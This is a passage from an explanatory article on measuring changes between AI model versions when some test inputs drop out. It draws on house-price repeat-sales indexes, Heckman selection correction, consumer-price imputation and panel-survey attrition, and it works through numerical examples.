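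Houses that resell are not typical of all houses. A new home cannot enter the index until its first buyer sells it. Cheaper homes also tend to resell more often, perhaps because young owners move to larger homes. Miller and Maguire (2020), in *A rapidly updating stratified mix-adjusted median property price index model*, cite a study in which 30% of apartments resold but only 7% of detached houses did. Clapp and Giaccotto studied houses in and around Hartford, Connecticut, and found that those sold once between 1981 and 1988 cost about 15% more on average than those sold twice. Houses sold twice cost about 7% more than those sold three or more times.

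Even a house that resells may have changed between sales. If the owner adds a bedroom, part of the price rise is the value of the bedroom. Clapp and Giaccotto therefore dropped houses whose official tax valuation had changed, since building work that needs a permit usually leads to a new valuation. This makes the pairs more comparable, but it also removes the houses that owners chose to improve. Evaluators must likewise choose whether to drop inputs that they have to edit before a new model version will accept them.

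### How much bias this causes

The 15% price gap in Hartford does not bias an index if both groups' prices grew at the same rate. Similarly, missing inputs can be harder than the rest without biasing a same-input comparison. Clapp and Giaccotto found that price trends for resold houses could differ from the overall trend over periods of two to ten quarters, but not systematically over three years or more.

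The US housing finance regulator, FHFA, looked for this kind of bias in its own repeat-sales index (FHFA, 2010). In California, prices rose between sales by an average of 4.33% a year for homes sold twice, 5.01% for those sold three times and 5.23% for those sold four times. Growth therefore rose with the number of sales among these homes, which supplied 99.6% of the pairs. FHFA saw no link between growth and the number of sales, partly because growth was lower among homes that sold more than four times.

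FHFA calculated separate indexes for homes sold twice and homes sold more often. These are better evidence because they compare prices over the same periods. In California, the two indexes were almost identical except near the peak of the housing boom and the bottom of the crash. In the South Atlantic states, the index for homes sold more often was always higher, though the two grew at similar yearly rates. Every home in the data had sold at least twice, so the indexes don't show what happened to the prices of homes that sold once.

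Other studies did find bias, and it depended on the state of the market. *Sample Selection Bias and Repeat-Sales Index Estimates* (Gatzlaff and Haurin, 1997) compared an index of resold homes in Dade County, Florida, with an estimate for all homes there, and found that the index had a bias that closely followed changes in the economy. *Selection bias in housing price indexes* (2023) reports that selection made Florida's prices from 2002 to 2020 look significantly more volatile than they were. The direction of the bias can also vary. *Selection Bias in Repeat-Sales Price Indexes* (Karato, 2014), a study of Tokyo's Setagaya ward, found signs that an index of homes sold twice understates prices in the wider market.

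### Paintings that sell because they have gained value

Selection is harder to deal with when the price change affects whether a house sells. If owners hold on to houses that have lost value, the remaining sales will overstate price growth, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *A Guide to Aggregate House Price Measures* (2007) points out.

Korteweg, Kräussl and Verwijmeren (2016), in *Does it Pay to Invest in Art*, measured this effect in the art market, using 32,928 paintings that sold 69,103 times between 1960 and 2013. They estimated that a painting that had gained 10% in the year since its last sale had a 5.33% chance of selling in the next year, compared with 4.54% for one that had lost 10%. Large gains and large losses both made a sale more likely than small ones did.

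The ordinary repeat-sales index for these paintings rose from 100 in 1960 to 5,429 in 2013. When Korteweg and colleagues corrected for selection, the 2013 value fell to about 1,895 and the average annual return fell from 8.7% to 6.3%. The bias can reverse in a severe slump, when paintings with large losses are especially likely to sell. Both indexes use only paintings that sold more than once, so the size of the correction depends on the statistical model rather than a direct comparison with paintings that sold once.

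The blocked and unscorable replies described earlier cause a similar problem. Evaluators cannot fix it just by matching the missing inputs to others on the same topic, because the new version's behavior caused them to be missing.

### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman proposed a two-step correction for such cases in 1979. It models the change d and the chance of observing it together. Let x stand for the characteristics that affect the change and z for those that affect whether the change is observable:

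d = x·β + ε

S = 1 if z·γ + η > 0, and 0 otherwise

As in the first section, S is 1 for cases in the common set. The unexplained parts ε and η follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ and 1 and correlation ρ. Among the observed cases, the average change is then

x·β + ρσ·λ(z·γ), where λ(a) = φ(a) / Φ(a)

Φ(z·γ) is the probability of observing the case, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the same point. The ratio λ is close to zero for cases almost certain to be observed and grows as observation becomes less likely.

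The researcher first uses all the cases, including those with no observed change, to estimate the probability that each case's change is observed, and calculates λ from that probability. The researcher then adds λ to the regression for the observed changes. If the assumptions hold, the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the regression estimates the change without selection bias.

For this to work reliably, researchers need a variable that affects whether they can observe a case but not how much the case changed. Without one, λ depends on the same characteristics as the change itself, and researchers can hardly distinguish selection from a real difference between groups.

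Suppose a company assigns users at random to two data centres. A lenient privacy filter leaves 90% of conversations available for testing at the first centre, and a strict filter leaves 50% at the second. On a 100-point quality scale, the new version scores 1.2 points lower than the old one on the first centre's remaining conversations and 1.8 points lower on the second's. Random assignment means the true average change should be the same at both centres, so the filters explain the difference.

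λ is 0.195 at 90% and 0.798 at 50%. The measured change falls by 0.6 points as λ rises by about 0.6, so ρσ is about −1. Extrapolating to λ = 0, where no conversations are missing, gives a true change of −1.0. Pooling the available conversations without a correction would give −1.4.

The estimate depends on the bell-curve assumption, because nobody observed a centre that kept everything. That assumption fits yes-or-no scores from single replies poorly, since the change can only be −1, 0 or +1. Suitable variables are also hard to find. For example, an attached file makes an input harder to re-ask, but the new version may also handle files differently.

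Korteweg and colleagues used the time since a painting's last sale, assuming that it affects the chance of another sale but not how the painting's price will change next, since buyers already know when it last sold.

They also argue that the standard Heckman method wastes information, because it treats each observation as independent. A painting's value this year depends on its value last year, even if it sold in neither. They therefore estimated a value for every painting in every year. In some versions of the model they also used failed auctions. When a painting failed to reach its seller's minimum price, they treated the auction house's low estimate as an upper limit on its value, since the minimum cannot exceed that estimate. Similarly, if a reply is already harmful when a token limit cuts it off, an evaluator can count it as harmful without seeing the rest.

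### Using the single sales

Economists can include homes that sold only once by adjusting for their features. Hedonic regression replaces the house effect with estimated values for features such as floor area, location and number of bedrooms. Economists can then use the sale of a three-bedroom house last year and the sale of a similar house this year to help measure how prices have changed.

Miller and Maguire point out that this takes a lot of detailed data and that a model with so many features can easily fit noise. Important features may also be missing from the records. Charlin and Cifuentes (2013) report in *An Investor-Oriented Metric for the Art Market* that hedonic models often explain about 60% or less of the variation in art prices. Repeat-sales regressions avoid that problem but typically use less than a quarter of the available data.

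In Hartford, Clapp and Giaccotto used only one feature, each house's official tax valuation from before the study period, to summarize its size, location and condition. This let them estimate price trends for homes that had sold only once. An evaluator could similarly compare two versions on different inputs by recording each input's topic, language and length, or by having people rate its difficulty before either version answers it. But two tax law questions of the same length and difficulty rating can still differ in ways that affect a model's answers, and pairing would have removed those differences.

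Hybrid models use both repeat and single sales. *An Autoregressive Approach to House Price Modeling* (Nagaraja, Brown and Zhao, 2011) describes one that needs only prices, dates and addresses. It predicts the price of a home's first recorded sale from the period and postal code, and for later sales it also uses the previous price. The model gives a previous price less weight as it gets older, and gives single sales less weight than repeat sales because their prices are harder to predict.

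In tests on the 20 metropolitan areas, Nagaraja, Brown and Wachter found that this index predicted individual sale prices better overall than four repeat-sales indexes. But they tested it only on homes that had sold at least twice, because the repeat-sales methods cannot predict prices for other homes. The result therefore shows that single sales help predict resale prices, but it does not show whether the index is accurate for homes that never resell.

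In an earlier comparison, *On Choosing Among House Price Index Methodologies*, Case, Pollakowski and Wachter (1991) tested repeat-sales, hedonic and hybrid models on detailed data from one local market and called the results ambiguous. The repeat-sales model seemed to have the expected problems, but differences between homes that sold once and homes that resold appeared to bias the hedonic and hybrid models as well. The hybrid model was also not clearly more precise than the others.

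The company in the first section could use a simple hybrid. It had 800 inputs that it could rerun, on which harmful replies fell by 1 point, and 200 with files or tools that it could not. The old version's original replies to those 200 were harmful 3% of the time. Suppose the company takes 200 new inputs with files or tools from the next month and finds that 6% of the new version's replies are harmful. Combining the two parts gives

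0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+3) = −0.2 points

This matches the true change, provided that the new file and tool inputs are like the old ones. The estimate is also noisier. The unpaired difference of 3 points has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the old version also gave harmful replies to all eight of the other 800 inputs where the new version did, the combined estimate would have a standard error of about 0.5 points and a 95% interval from about −1.2 to +0.8. The company would no longer claim to have halved its rate of harmful replies, but it still wouldn't know whether the overall rate had risen or fallen.

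*Selection bias in housing price indexes* takes another approach, keeping the paired sales but letting the price change depend on a home's features. If small flats rose in price by 8% and large houses by 4%, the index can apply each figure to all homes of that kind, including those that did not sell. Evaluators can do the same with any recorded feature of an input, as long as it varies within the common set. If no input in the common set includes a file, the paired results can't show how behaviour with files changed.

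### What evaluators can do that economists cannot

Economists cannot make owners sell their houses, but an evaluator can run any compatible input on the old version while it is still available. Running a random sample of inputs on both versions before the old one shuts down is therefore much better than estimating a selection correction afterwards. After the shutdown, the old version's saved replies are like past sale prices, and an input with no saved reply is like a house that has never sold. Inputs that the old version could never accept are like unsold houses even before the shutdown.

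An evaluator can also ask a model the same question ten times and average the scores, or run a null test to measure the noise. A house normally sells for only one price at a time, so economists have to infer the noise from differences between houses.

These advantages matter because the repeat-sales model assumes that every house shares the same market trend, apart from noise. This assumption is a reasonable starting point for houses in one city but a much worse one for inputs to a language model. In Cacioli's test of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, nearly as many questions became reliably harder for the model as became reliably easier.

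In the three-house example, the regression treated the disagreement between house C and the other two as noise. If A, B and C were prompts, the disagreement might instead mean that newer versions had improved more on prompts like C. An evaluator who still had all three versions could check this by running every prompt several times on each version.

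## How do price statisticians handle products that appear and disappear?

A consumer price index measures how the prices households pay for the same goods and services change over time. In the matched-model method, statisticians record the prices of a sample of products and later price exactly the same products again. Like a same-input comparison, this keeps differences between products out of the result, but it covers only products on sale in both periods. A discontinued laptop may have no current price anywhere, whereas a house that nobody sells still has some value. Statistical offices deal with missing prices every month and have written rules for handling them.

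### Products that leave because they are outdated

When a faster computer arrives, slower ones lose value, and shops tend to stop selling the ones that have lost most. Pakes (2003) argues in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* that a matched index therefore leaves out the largest price falls. Suppose a shop sells ten equally popular models. Two stay on sale at the same price, and the other eight disappear but would now have sold for 20% less. The matched index shows no change, although the average fall over all ten is 16%.

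Pakes filled in the missing prices with hedonic regression, the feature-based method from the last section. To price a 1997 computer that was no longer on sale in 1998, Pakes fitted an equation to the 1998 computers, using features such as speed, memory and disk size, and put the old computer's features into it. The index is then

Σ qᵢ · h_new(xᵢ) / Σ qᵢ · pᵢ

where pᵢ is computer i's price in the old year, qᵢ is the number sold that year, and h_new(xᵢ) is the estimated price of its features in the new year.

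| | 1995–96 | 1996–97 | 1997–98 | 1998–99 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic index | −9.7% | −10.8% | −29.5% | −15.5% | −16.4% |
| Matched, old year's sales as weights | −1.3% | −0.2% | −8.0% | −1.1% | −2.7% |
| Matched, both years' sales as weights | +1.2% | +0.2% | +9.0% | +1.1% | +2.8% |
| Computers matched | 16.6% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 11.5% | 14.7% |

The gap was widest in 1997–98, when Intel's Pentium II chip made most older machines obsolete. Only 16 of the 199 computers from 1997 had a match in 1998. Many of the 16 were early Pentium II models whose prices and sales had risen, which is why one matched index went up 9%.

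Both methods are imprecise here, because sixteen computers is a very small sample and Pakes's basic equations explained only 31% to 50% of the variation in prices. But the hedonic estimate for 1997–98 has a standard error of 4.5 points, far less than the difference between that estimate and either matched index.

Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms (2003), in *When Do Matched-Model and Hedonic Techniques Yield Similar Price Measures?*, reply that matching works well if statisticians do it often enough. Matching and hedonic regression treat products differently only when they enter or leave the market, and few products do so in a short period. In their quarterly data on 44 Intel processors from 1993 to 1999, prices fell by an average of 18.00% a quarter with matching and 18.21% with regression. They expect a larger gap with annual data, which Pakes used.

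This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their regression uses no features and gives each chip its own constant, much as a repeat-sales regression does for each house, so it assumes that a chip that left the market would have followed the same trend as the rest. Pakes disputes that assumption. When they used each chip's speed instead, the average fall was 16.29%, which is smaller than the matched figure and so doesn't support Pakes either. However, they attribute the smaller fall to flaws in that equation.

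Whether frequent matching removes the bias depends on when products lose their value. If a laptop gets a little cheaper every month before it disappears, monthly prices record nearly all of the fall, but if shops withdraw it the day a better model arrives, even weekly prices miss its loss of value. The products lost from the sample each month also add up. Pakes reports that the US statistics office could match about 85% of its computers exactly from one month to the next. At that rate, only 14% could still be matched after a year.

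Evaluators can likewise compare each release with the previous one as soon as it comes out, while most inputs still work on both. This catches gradual changes in behaviour, but it doesn't help when the change itself makes an input unusable, such as when a new safety classifier blocks it.

### What a statistics office does when a product vanishes

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* handbook, a data collector who can't find a product looks for the closest replacement in the same shop and describes it on a checklist. An analyst then decides how to use the new price. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a chapter in the international manual on consumer prices, covers the same problem. The table lists the main methods from both sources and what each method would mean for a missing input.

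| Method | Assumption | Equivalent for model inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | The replacement is as good as the old product | Treat a lightly edited input as the same input |
| Quality adjustment | The value of the difference is known | Correct the score for the known effect of the edit |
| Overlap pricing | The price gap while both are on sale reflects quality | Run old and new inputs on one version, and treat the score gap as a difference in difficulty |
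| Mean imputation | The missing price moved like the others | Leave the input out |
| Class-mean imputation | It moved like the prices of other products being replaced | Use the change on other inputs that had to be rewritten |
| Carrying forward | The price has not changed | Reuse the old version's score for the new version |

Quality adjustment is simplest when products differ only in size. If two units of a new product do the work of three units of the old one, and each new unit costs twice as much as an old unit, the true price rise is 33%, not 100%.

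In the IMF's example of overlap pricing, a shop's old model costs 6.18 in May and its replacement costs 5.25. The replacement still costs 5.25 in June, so comparing that with the old model's May price would show a 15% fall. Overlap pricing treats the gap in May as a difference in quality and follows only the replacement from then on, so the index doesn't change in June. In July the replacement's price rises to 5.99, and the index rises 14%.

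The method fails if the price gap in the overlap month reflects something other than quality, such as a clearance sale of the old product. The IMF therefore advises switching before a product reaches the end of its life. An evaluator who replaces a test set also needs the difference in difficulty between the old and new sets to be the same for both model versions. If the new set contains more legal questions and the next version is unusually good at law, the correction will be wrong for that version.

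Leaving a product out gives the same result as assuming that its price moved like the average of the rest. An evaluator who reports only the common set is therefore assuming that results on the other inputs changed by the same average amount, usually without checking. Carrying forward the last price is generally worse because it pulls the measured change towards zero. The IMF advises against it except in special cases, such as prices that change on announced dates.

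Class-mean imputation could suit some of the interface changes described earlier. Prices often jump when car makers bring out new models, so price changes for the car models that stayed on sale are a poor guide to price changes for those that were replaced. Similarly, if a new version rejects prefilled replies, evaluators may best estimate the change on an attack they can't translate from the change on other prefilled attacks they managed to rewrite.

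Hedonic imputation lets evaluators use more of what they know about each missing input. They would fit the new version's scores to features such as topic, length and the old version's score, then predict its score on the inputs it could not receive. Pakes also describes a "complete hybrid", which keeps the measured change wherever there is a match and uses the estimate only for the rest. For personal computers, it showed prices falling by an average of 18.2% a year. If the full hedonic index proves too noisy, Pakes prefers the hybrid to a purely matched index. Pakes leaves the choice between the hybrid and the full hedonic index open until someone tests both on monthly data. The calculation in the last section, which used new file and tool inputs to stand in for 200 old ones, was a crude hybrid.

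Pakes also checked whether the features of each discontinued computer were within the range of those still on sale. Excluding the computers outside that range changed the average price fall only from 16.4% to 15.6%. The check could matter much more for model inputs, because an equation fitted to short documents may be badly wrong about long ones.

### Products with no predecessor

A completely new product has no earlier price to compare. The IMF gives the example of the zip fastener. People who switched from buttons were better off immediately, but an index that adds zips once two months of prices are available never includes that gain. In theory, economists could use the price at which nobody would have bought a zip in the month before zips appeared, but the IMF considers the tools for estimating it impractical for official indexes.

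Official indexes tend to add new products late. Matsumoto and Stockburger explain in *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes* (2025) that the US statistical office replaces most of its product sample gradually over four years. Electric bicycles could enter as a new kind of bicycle when that category's sample was replaced, but smartwatches did not fit neatly into any category. The index misses any price changes that happen before a product enters the sample.

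A test set that contains only old inputs will be similarly late to cover a new ability, such as operating a web browser. Evaluators can start a separate series with the first version that has the ability. If harmful browser actions then fall from 5% to 3% in the next version, that is an improvement over the first, but it doesn't cancel the harm that the browser tool introduced.

### Old weights and new weights

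Statisticians also have to decide how much weight to give each product. A Laspeyres index uses the quantities people bought in the old period, and a Paasche index uses those from the new period. This choice can reverse the answer, as the first section showed for harmful replies and the table shows for refusals.

| Use | Share of old month | Share of new month | Refusals, old version | Refusals, new version |
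|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 80% | 2% | 4% |
| Medical questions | 50% | 20% | 10% | 6% |

The refusal rate falls from 6.0% to 5.0% on the old month's mix but rises from 3.6% to 4.4% on the new month's mix, which contains more coding. The company observes a fall from 6.0% to 4.4%, mostly because people asked fewer medical questions.

A Fisher index is a compromise. It multiplies the Laspeyres and Paasche ratios and takes the square root:

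√(5.0/6.0 × 4.4/3.6) = 1.009

This shows a rise of about 1%, or practically no change. It treats the two months evenly, but a reader who saw only this figure would not learn that refusals had doubled in coding and fallen by 40% on medical questions.

Experts generally prefer indexes that use both periods' weights, according to the IMF's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development*, but statistical offices rarely know recent spending in time. The main US index for 2024 used spending from 2022, as Matsumoto and Stockburger explain, while final figures for an index with current weights come out about a year late. AI developers have the same delay, because before a release they can only apply the old month's weights. They can add the new weights once people are using the new version.

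### Chaining and chain drift

After several years, few of the original products are still on sale. Statisticians can still match most products by comparing each month only with the month before and multiplying the results together, which is called chaining. If prices fall and then recover, a chained index may not return to its original level, because the fall and the recovery may get different weights.

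Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, illustrates this with two products that normally cost 1 each. A shop usually sells 10 units of the first and 100 of the second. It then halves the price of the first for one period and sells 5,000 units. When the price goes back to 1, sales drop to a single unit because people have stocked up. The two Laspeyres links are

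(0.5 × 10 + 100) / (1 × 10 + 100) = 0.955

(1 × 5,000 + 100) / (0.5 × 5,000 + 100) = 1.962

The index weights the price cut by 10 units sold and the return to normal by 5,000. Multiplying the links gives 1.87, so the chained index shows an 87% rise even though both prices are back where they started, an error called chain drift. A chained Fisher index is much closer but still ends 2% too low, because sales had not yet returned to normal when the price did.

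Chained indexes can give absurd results on real supermarket data. In *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2009) calculated chained indexes from weekly, monthly and quarterly data for 19 types of product sold in over 100 Australian shops. In the version published in 2011, the choice of time period changed the estimates by between 0.28% and 29.73% for Fisher-type indexes, and by as much as 46,464% for the others. So frequent linking, which protects against losing products, also exposes an index to the most drift.

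The same thing can happen with a series of model releases. Suppose version 1 refuses 10% of medical questions, version 2 refuses 30%, and version 3 goes back to 10%, while refusals on everything else stay the same. Medical questions make up 50% of use under version 1, drop to 10% under version 2 as annoyed users leave, and recover to 40% under version 3. If each link is weighted by usage under the earlier version, the first link is 0.5 × 20 = +10 points and the second is 0.1 × (−20) = −2 points. The chain shows refusals up by 8 points, even though version 3 behaves exactly like version 1. Averaging the two versions' weights in each link reduces the error to 1 point.

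If evaluators use the same inputs and weights in every link, the changes add up without drift, but fewer inputs work on every version as the series gets longer. If version 1 is still available, evaluators can compare it directly with version 3 and see that nothing has changed.

Ivancic and colleagues recommend a method that uses all the possible comparisons, which economists had developed to compare prices between countries. Adapted to differences between model versions, it is

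G(j, k) = average over all versions l of [D(j, l) + D(l, k)]

where D(j, l) is the measured change from version j to version l on whatever inputs they share. In the example with averaged weights, going from version 1 to version 3 through version 2 gives +1. The other two routes, with l equal to 1 or 3, are just the direct comparison and give 0. The average is +0.3 points. This is worse than the direct comparison alone, but with real data, where each pair of versions shares different inputs and every comparison is noisy, the average makes use of inputs that a direct comparison would discard. Adding a new version changes all the earlier figures, so Ivancic and colleagues recalculate over only the latest 13 months and use the result to extend the published index.

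### New and abandoned uses

Economists who study productivity have to account for firms that open and close. An industry's average productivity can rise because existing firms improve, productive firms open, or unproductive firms close. Melitz and Polanec (2015) separate these effects, and their method also applies directly to uses of a model.

Let C₁ and C₂ be the rates of some behaviour, such as harmful replies, in uses that continue from the first month to the second. Let A₁ be the rate in abandoned uses, which made up a share a of the first month, and N₂ the rate in new uses, which make up a share n of the second. Then

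total change = (C₂ − C₁) + n(N₂ − C₂) + a(C₁ − A₁)

Suppose the rate of harmful replies in continuing uses falls from 2% to 1%. Abandoned uses made up 10% of the first month and had a rate of 4%. New uses make up 20% of the second month and have a rate of 2%. The overall rate falls from 2.2% to 1.2%. Continuing uses contribute −1.0 percentage points to this change, new uses +0.2 and abandoned uses −0.2.

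An earlier method, by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), compares new and closed firms with the whole industry's average in the first period. Here that average is 2.2%, so new uses contribute 0.2 × (2.0 − 2.2) = −0.04 points and appear to have slightly improved the model's overall record. Melitz and Polanec object that this credits new firms with progress that existing firms also made. The new version is twice as likely to give a harmful reply in new uses as in continuing ones, so Melitz and Polanec's method better shows the developer where to look for problems.

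The older method is more informative about continuing uses, because it separates changes in behaviour from changes in the mix. In the refusals example, where nothing enters or leaves, it splits the observed fall of 1.6 points into three parts:

- −1.0 from changed refusal rates at the old shares, which is the Laspeyres result
- −2.4 from people moving towards coding, where refusals had been rarer
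- +1.8 from people moving towards the use where refusals were rising.

Adding the first and last parts gives +0.8, the Paasche result. The two-part split in the first section assigns the last part to composition change.

All of these results depend on what counts as one use. If every distinct prompt is a separate use, nearly every use is new or abandoned each month. If all coding is one use, a shift from writing small scripts to running company servers looks like a change in behaviour within a continuing use. Evaluators should fix the categories before they see the results, and check whether finer or coarser ones would change the conclusion.

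Evaluators can also run abandoned inputs on the new version, which economists can't do with a closed firm. If medical questions disappeared after an update and the new version refuses most of the old ones, the refusals may have driven people away. The overall refusal rate wouldn't show this, because people who leave stop sending questions that would be refused.

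## How do surveys and school tests handle people and questions that drop out?

A panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly, much as evaluators give the same inputs to one model version after another. Researchers can see how each person changes, but at every round they lose some people who move, die or stop answering. They call this loss attrition. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) reports that a study with monthly interviews during the 2008 US election cycle lost 36% of its respondents in less than a year.

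How much dropout harms a survey depends on why people leave. If people leave an income survey for reasons unrelated to their income, the survey only loses precision. If renters leave more often than homeowners, and the survey recorded who rents, researchers can give the remaining renters more weight. But if people stop answering in the month they lose their jobs, the survey never records the fall in income that made them leave.

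Statisticians call these cases "missing completely at random", "missing at random" and "not missing at random". "Missing at random" is a confusing name because it means random only among people with the same recorded traits. All three cases occur with model inputs. A disk failure deletes conversations regardless of content, a privacy filter removes more health conversations than others, and a safety classifier blocks the inputs on which the new version would have misbehaved. Deng and colleagues stress that researchers cannot tell from the panel alone whether attrition has biased their results.

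### A survey that lost half its members

The Panel Study of Income Dynamics began in 1968 with about 18,000 people in 4,800 American families. Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt (1998), in *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data*, found that 51% of those people were no longer in the survey by 1989. Excluding deaths, the loss was about 44%. The survey lost 12% after the first interview and roughly 3% a year after that.

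People who left were poorer and less educated at the start. The table gives the 1968 characteristics of men aged 25 to 64 who headed households.

| In 1968 | Stayed to 1989 | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Average labour income (1982 dollars) | $21,345 | $17,011 |
| Under 12 years of schooling | 31.5% | 52.5% |
| Married | 95.8% | 90.1% |
| Owned their home | 74.9% | 62.9% |

Fitzgerald and colleagues found that in 1989 the remaining sample was close to the Current Population Survey (CPS), although you would expect it to look too prosperous. The CPS is the monthly survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate, and it keeps recruiting new households. Among male household heads of the same ages, 81% in the panel and 79% in the CPS were married, 18% and 17% had less than 12 years of schooling, and average wages were about 3% higher in the panel. The panel figures are not corrected for attrition.

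Fitzgerald and colleagues give two main reasons. Most attrition was close to random, since all the 1968 variables they used together explained at most about 7% of the variation in who left. The differences also faded through regression to the mean. Of the men aged 25 to 40 in 1968 who stayed in the panel, 95% were married at the start, compared with 83% in the CPS. By 1989 the figures were 86% and 80%.

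Dropout may matter more when measuring change. Men whose earnings had fluctuated, or who had recently divorced or moved house, were more likely to leave, so the panel probably understates how unstable men's lives are. The researchers found no such pattern among women. They think the effect among men is too weak to cause much bias, but they could not check this against an outside source because the CPS does not follow people for long enough. Evaluators have the same difficulty, since a test set can have the right overall rate of harmful replies under the old version and still lack the inputs on which behaviour changed most.

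Fitzgerald and colleagues compared the first-year answers of people who later left the survey with everyone else's, and an evaluator can do the same with the old version's scores. In the 1,000-input example, the old version gave harmful replies to 3% of the inputs that could not be rerun and 2% of the others. A clear difference could suggest bias, but equal rates would not rule it out, because replies to the missing inputs could still have changed differently between versions.

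### Giving the remaining inputs more weight

When recorded traits explain the dropout, the standard correction is inverse-probability weighting. Each remaining case gets a weight of one divided by its chance of remaining, so it also represents similar cases that were lost. Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations and a privacy filter removes most of those about health. The last column shows how the new version's quality score differs from the old one's on the remaining conversations.

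| Topic | Original number | Remaining | Weight | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 400 | 160 (40%) | 2.5 | −3 points |
| Everything else | 600 | 540 (90%) | 1.11 | +2 points |

The plain average over the 700 remaining conversations is (160 × −3 + 540 × 2) / 700, a gain of 0.9 points. The weighted average is (400 × −3 + 600 × 2) / 1,000 = 0, so the new version is no better overall.

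Weighting reduces precision somewhat, because a few heavily weighted conversations have a large influence. If scores vary equally in both groups, the 700 weighted conversations are only as informative as 600 unweighted ones.

The correction fails if the filter removed the worst health conversations. Suppose quality fell by 8 points on the 240 missing ones. The average change in health is then −6 points and the overall change is −1.2, but the weighted estimate is still zero. Adding more recorded features helps if they predict which conversations are missing and how their quality changed. The old version's score is an obvious choice, and Fitzgerald and colleagues show that past outcomes can be used this way. But if a whole group is missing, such as every input with a file, weighting can't correct for the loss because no inputs from that group remain to be given extra weight.

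### Bringing in new people

A refreshment sample is a random sample of new people who answer the same questions as the panel's later round. *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 1998) shows how much researchers can learn from such a sample about the people who left, including when they left because of something the survey never recorded.

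Suppose a company uses this method to compare two model versions. The old version gave good replies to 72% of 1,000 inputs. Only 800 of those inputs can be run on the new version, and the number of good replies to them rises from 600 to 640, a gain of 5 points. The company then draws a fresh random sample from the same population, including kinds of input that could not be rerun on the old version, and finds that 75% of the new version's replies are good. The gain across all inputs is therefore 3 points. At that rate, the new version would have given about 750 good replies to the original 1,000 inputs, including about 110 to the 200 missing ones. The old version gave 120 good replies to those 200, so quality on them fell by about 5 points.

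This much follows from subtraction. Counting the flips among the missing inputs takes one more assumption, because the totals alone would allow anywhere from 10 to 90 of them to have gone from good to bad. Hirano and colleagues assume that

log[Pr(stays) / Pr(leaves)] = α₀ + α₁·Y₁ + α₂·Y₂

where Y₁ is the first answer and Y₂ the second, each 0 or 1. If α₂ is zero, dropout depends only on the recorded first answer. If it isn't, dropout depends on the answer nobody saw. The formula leaves out any extra effect of particular combinations of the two answers. For the company, this means that the old and new results are as strongly associated on the missing inputs as on the rest, as measured by the odds ratio (good-to-good times bad-to-bad, divided by the product of the two kinds of flip). That is enough to fill in the table.

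| Inputs | Good to good | Good to bad | Bad to good | Bad to bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 common | 540 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 missing (estimated) | 90 | 30 | 20 | 60 |

Deng and colleagues tested the method of Hirano and colleagues on 500 simulated panels in which dropout depended on the unseen answer. For one quantity with a true value of 0.30, a model that assumed recorded traits fully explained dropout gave an average estimate of 0.54, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true value. The Hirano method's estimates averaged 0.30, and 98% of its intervals contained the true value, but the simulated data satisfied the method's assumption. According to Hoonhout and Ridder (2019), in *Nonignorable Attrition in Multi-Period Panels With Refreshment Samples*, the method's model is just-identified in a two-round panel, meaning that the data supply exactly as much information as the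 model needs, which leaves none to test it.

Noise is a bigger practical problem. With 1,000 fresh inputs, the 75% figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Using it to estimate the result for the missing fifth multiplies that error by five, so the estimated 5-point fall on the missing inputs has a standard error of about 7 points. If the company can recognise which kind of input goes missing, it should sample more of it, as it did with files and tools in the house-price section.

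Deng and colleagues cite research showing that when a survey replaces lost cases with convenient substitutes, the substitutes tend to resemble the people who respond rather than the people who don't. Similarly, an evaluator who replaces every unusable prompt with one that runs on both versions restores the test set to its original size, but the set still underrepresents the kinds of prompts that were lost.

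### Replacing some of the sample every month

The CPS replaces part of its sample every month. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* page, the sample consists of eight groups, each representative of the country. Each group takes part for four months, leaves for eight and returns for another four, so three quarters of the sample is the same from one month to the next and half is the same as a year earlier. This overlap makes changes easier to measure, and comparing each new group with the older ones shows whether the older ones have become unusual.

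A high overall response rate can hide low response rates among households that recently joined a survey. Miller and Pitts (2026), in *More than Missing Data*, studied the Current Population Survey (CPS) after the US government shutdown in autumn 2025. By February 2026 the overall response rate seemed to have recovered, at 0.61 percentage points above its earlier trend. But 12 of the 13 response rates they could calculate for households that joined after the shutdown were below trend. Households that joined before the shutdown were responding unusually often, and without that the overall rate would have been 0.36 points below trend. The last of these earlier households will leave the sample by January 2027.

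A long-running set of test inputs can have the same problem. Prompts that have worked on five releases will probably work on a sixth, so the share of prompts that still run can stay high even when much of what users now send cannot be replayed. Reporting that share by the date each prompt entered the set would reveal the problem.

Being interviewed repeatedly also changes people's answers. Researchers linked the CPS records of household heads first interviewed between January 2007 and June 2010, then compared each person's answers over time and compared experienced respondents with newcomers. Repeated interviewing lowered the measured unemployment rate, mainly because more people said they had left the labour force, which removes them from the calculation. Neither dropout nor how the interviews were conducted explained the effect.

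A fixed model version with no memory between tests cannot learn from earlier tests, but the developer can train its successor on the questions. Rotating the questions makes such training easier to detect, because each new batch provides the fresh prompts needed for the exposure check described earlier.

The Bureau also plans to test online responses to the CPS. The government wants to allow them because the percentage of households that respond has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s over 15 years. People may answer differently on a screen than to an interviewer, which could change the measured unemployment rate even if the economy stayed the same. The Bureau's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) therefore proposes running a second survey of 45,000 households a month beside the official one for about 18 months. With two months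 of data, it could detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points in the unemployment rate. The parallel survey before the last big redesign, in 1994, also lasted 18 months but covered only 12,000 households.

### How far the missing cases could move the answer

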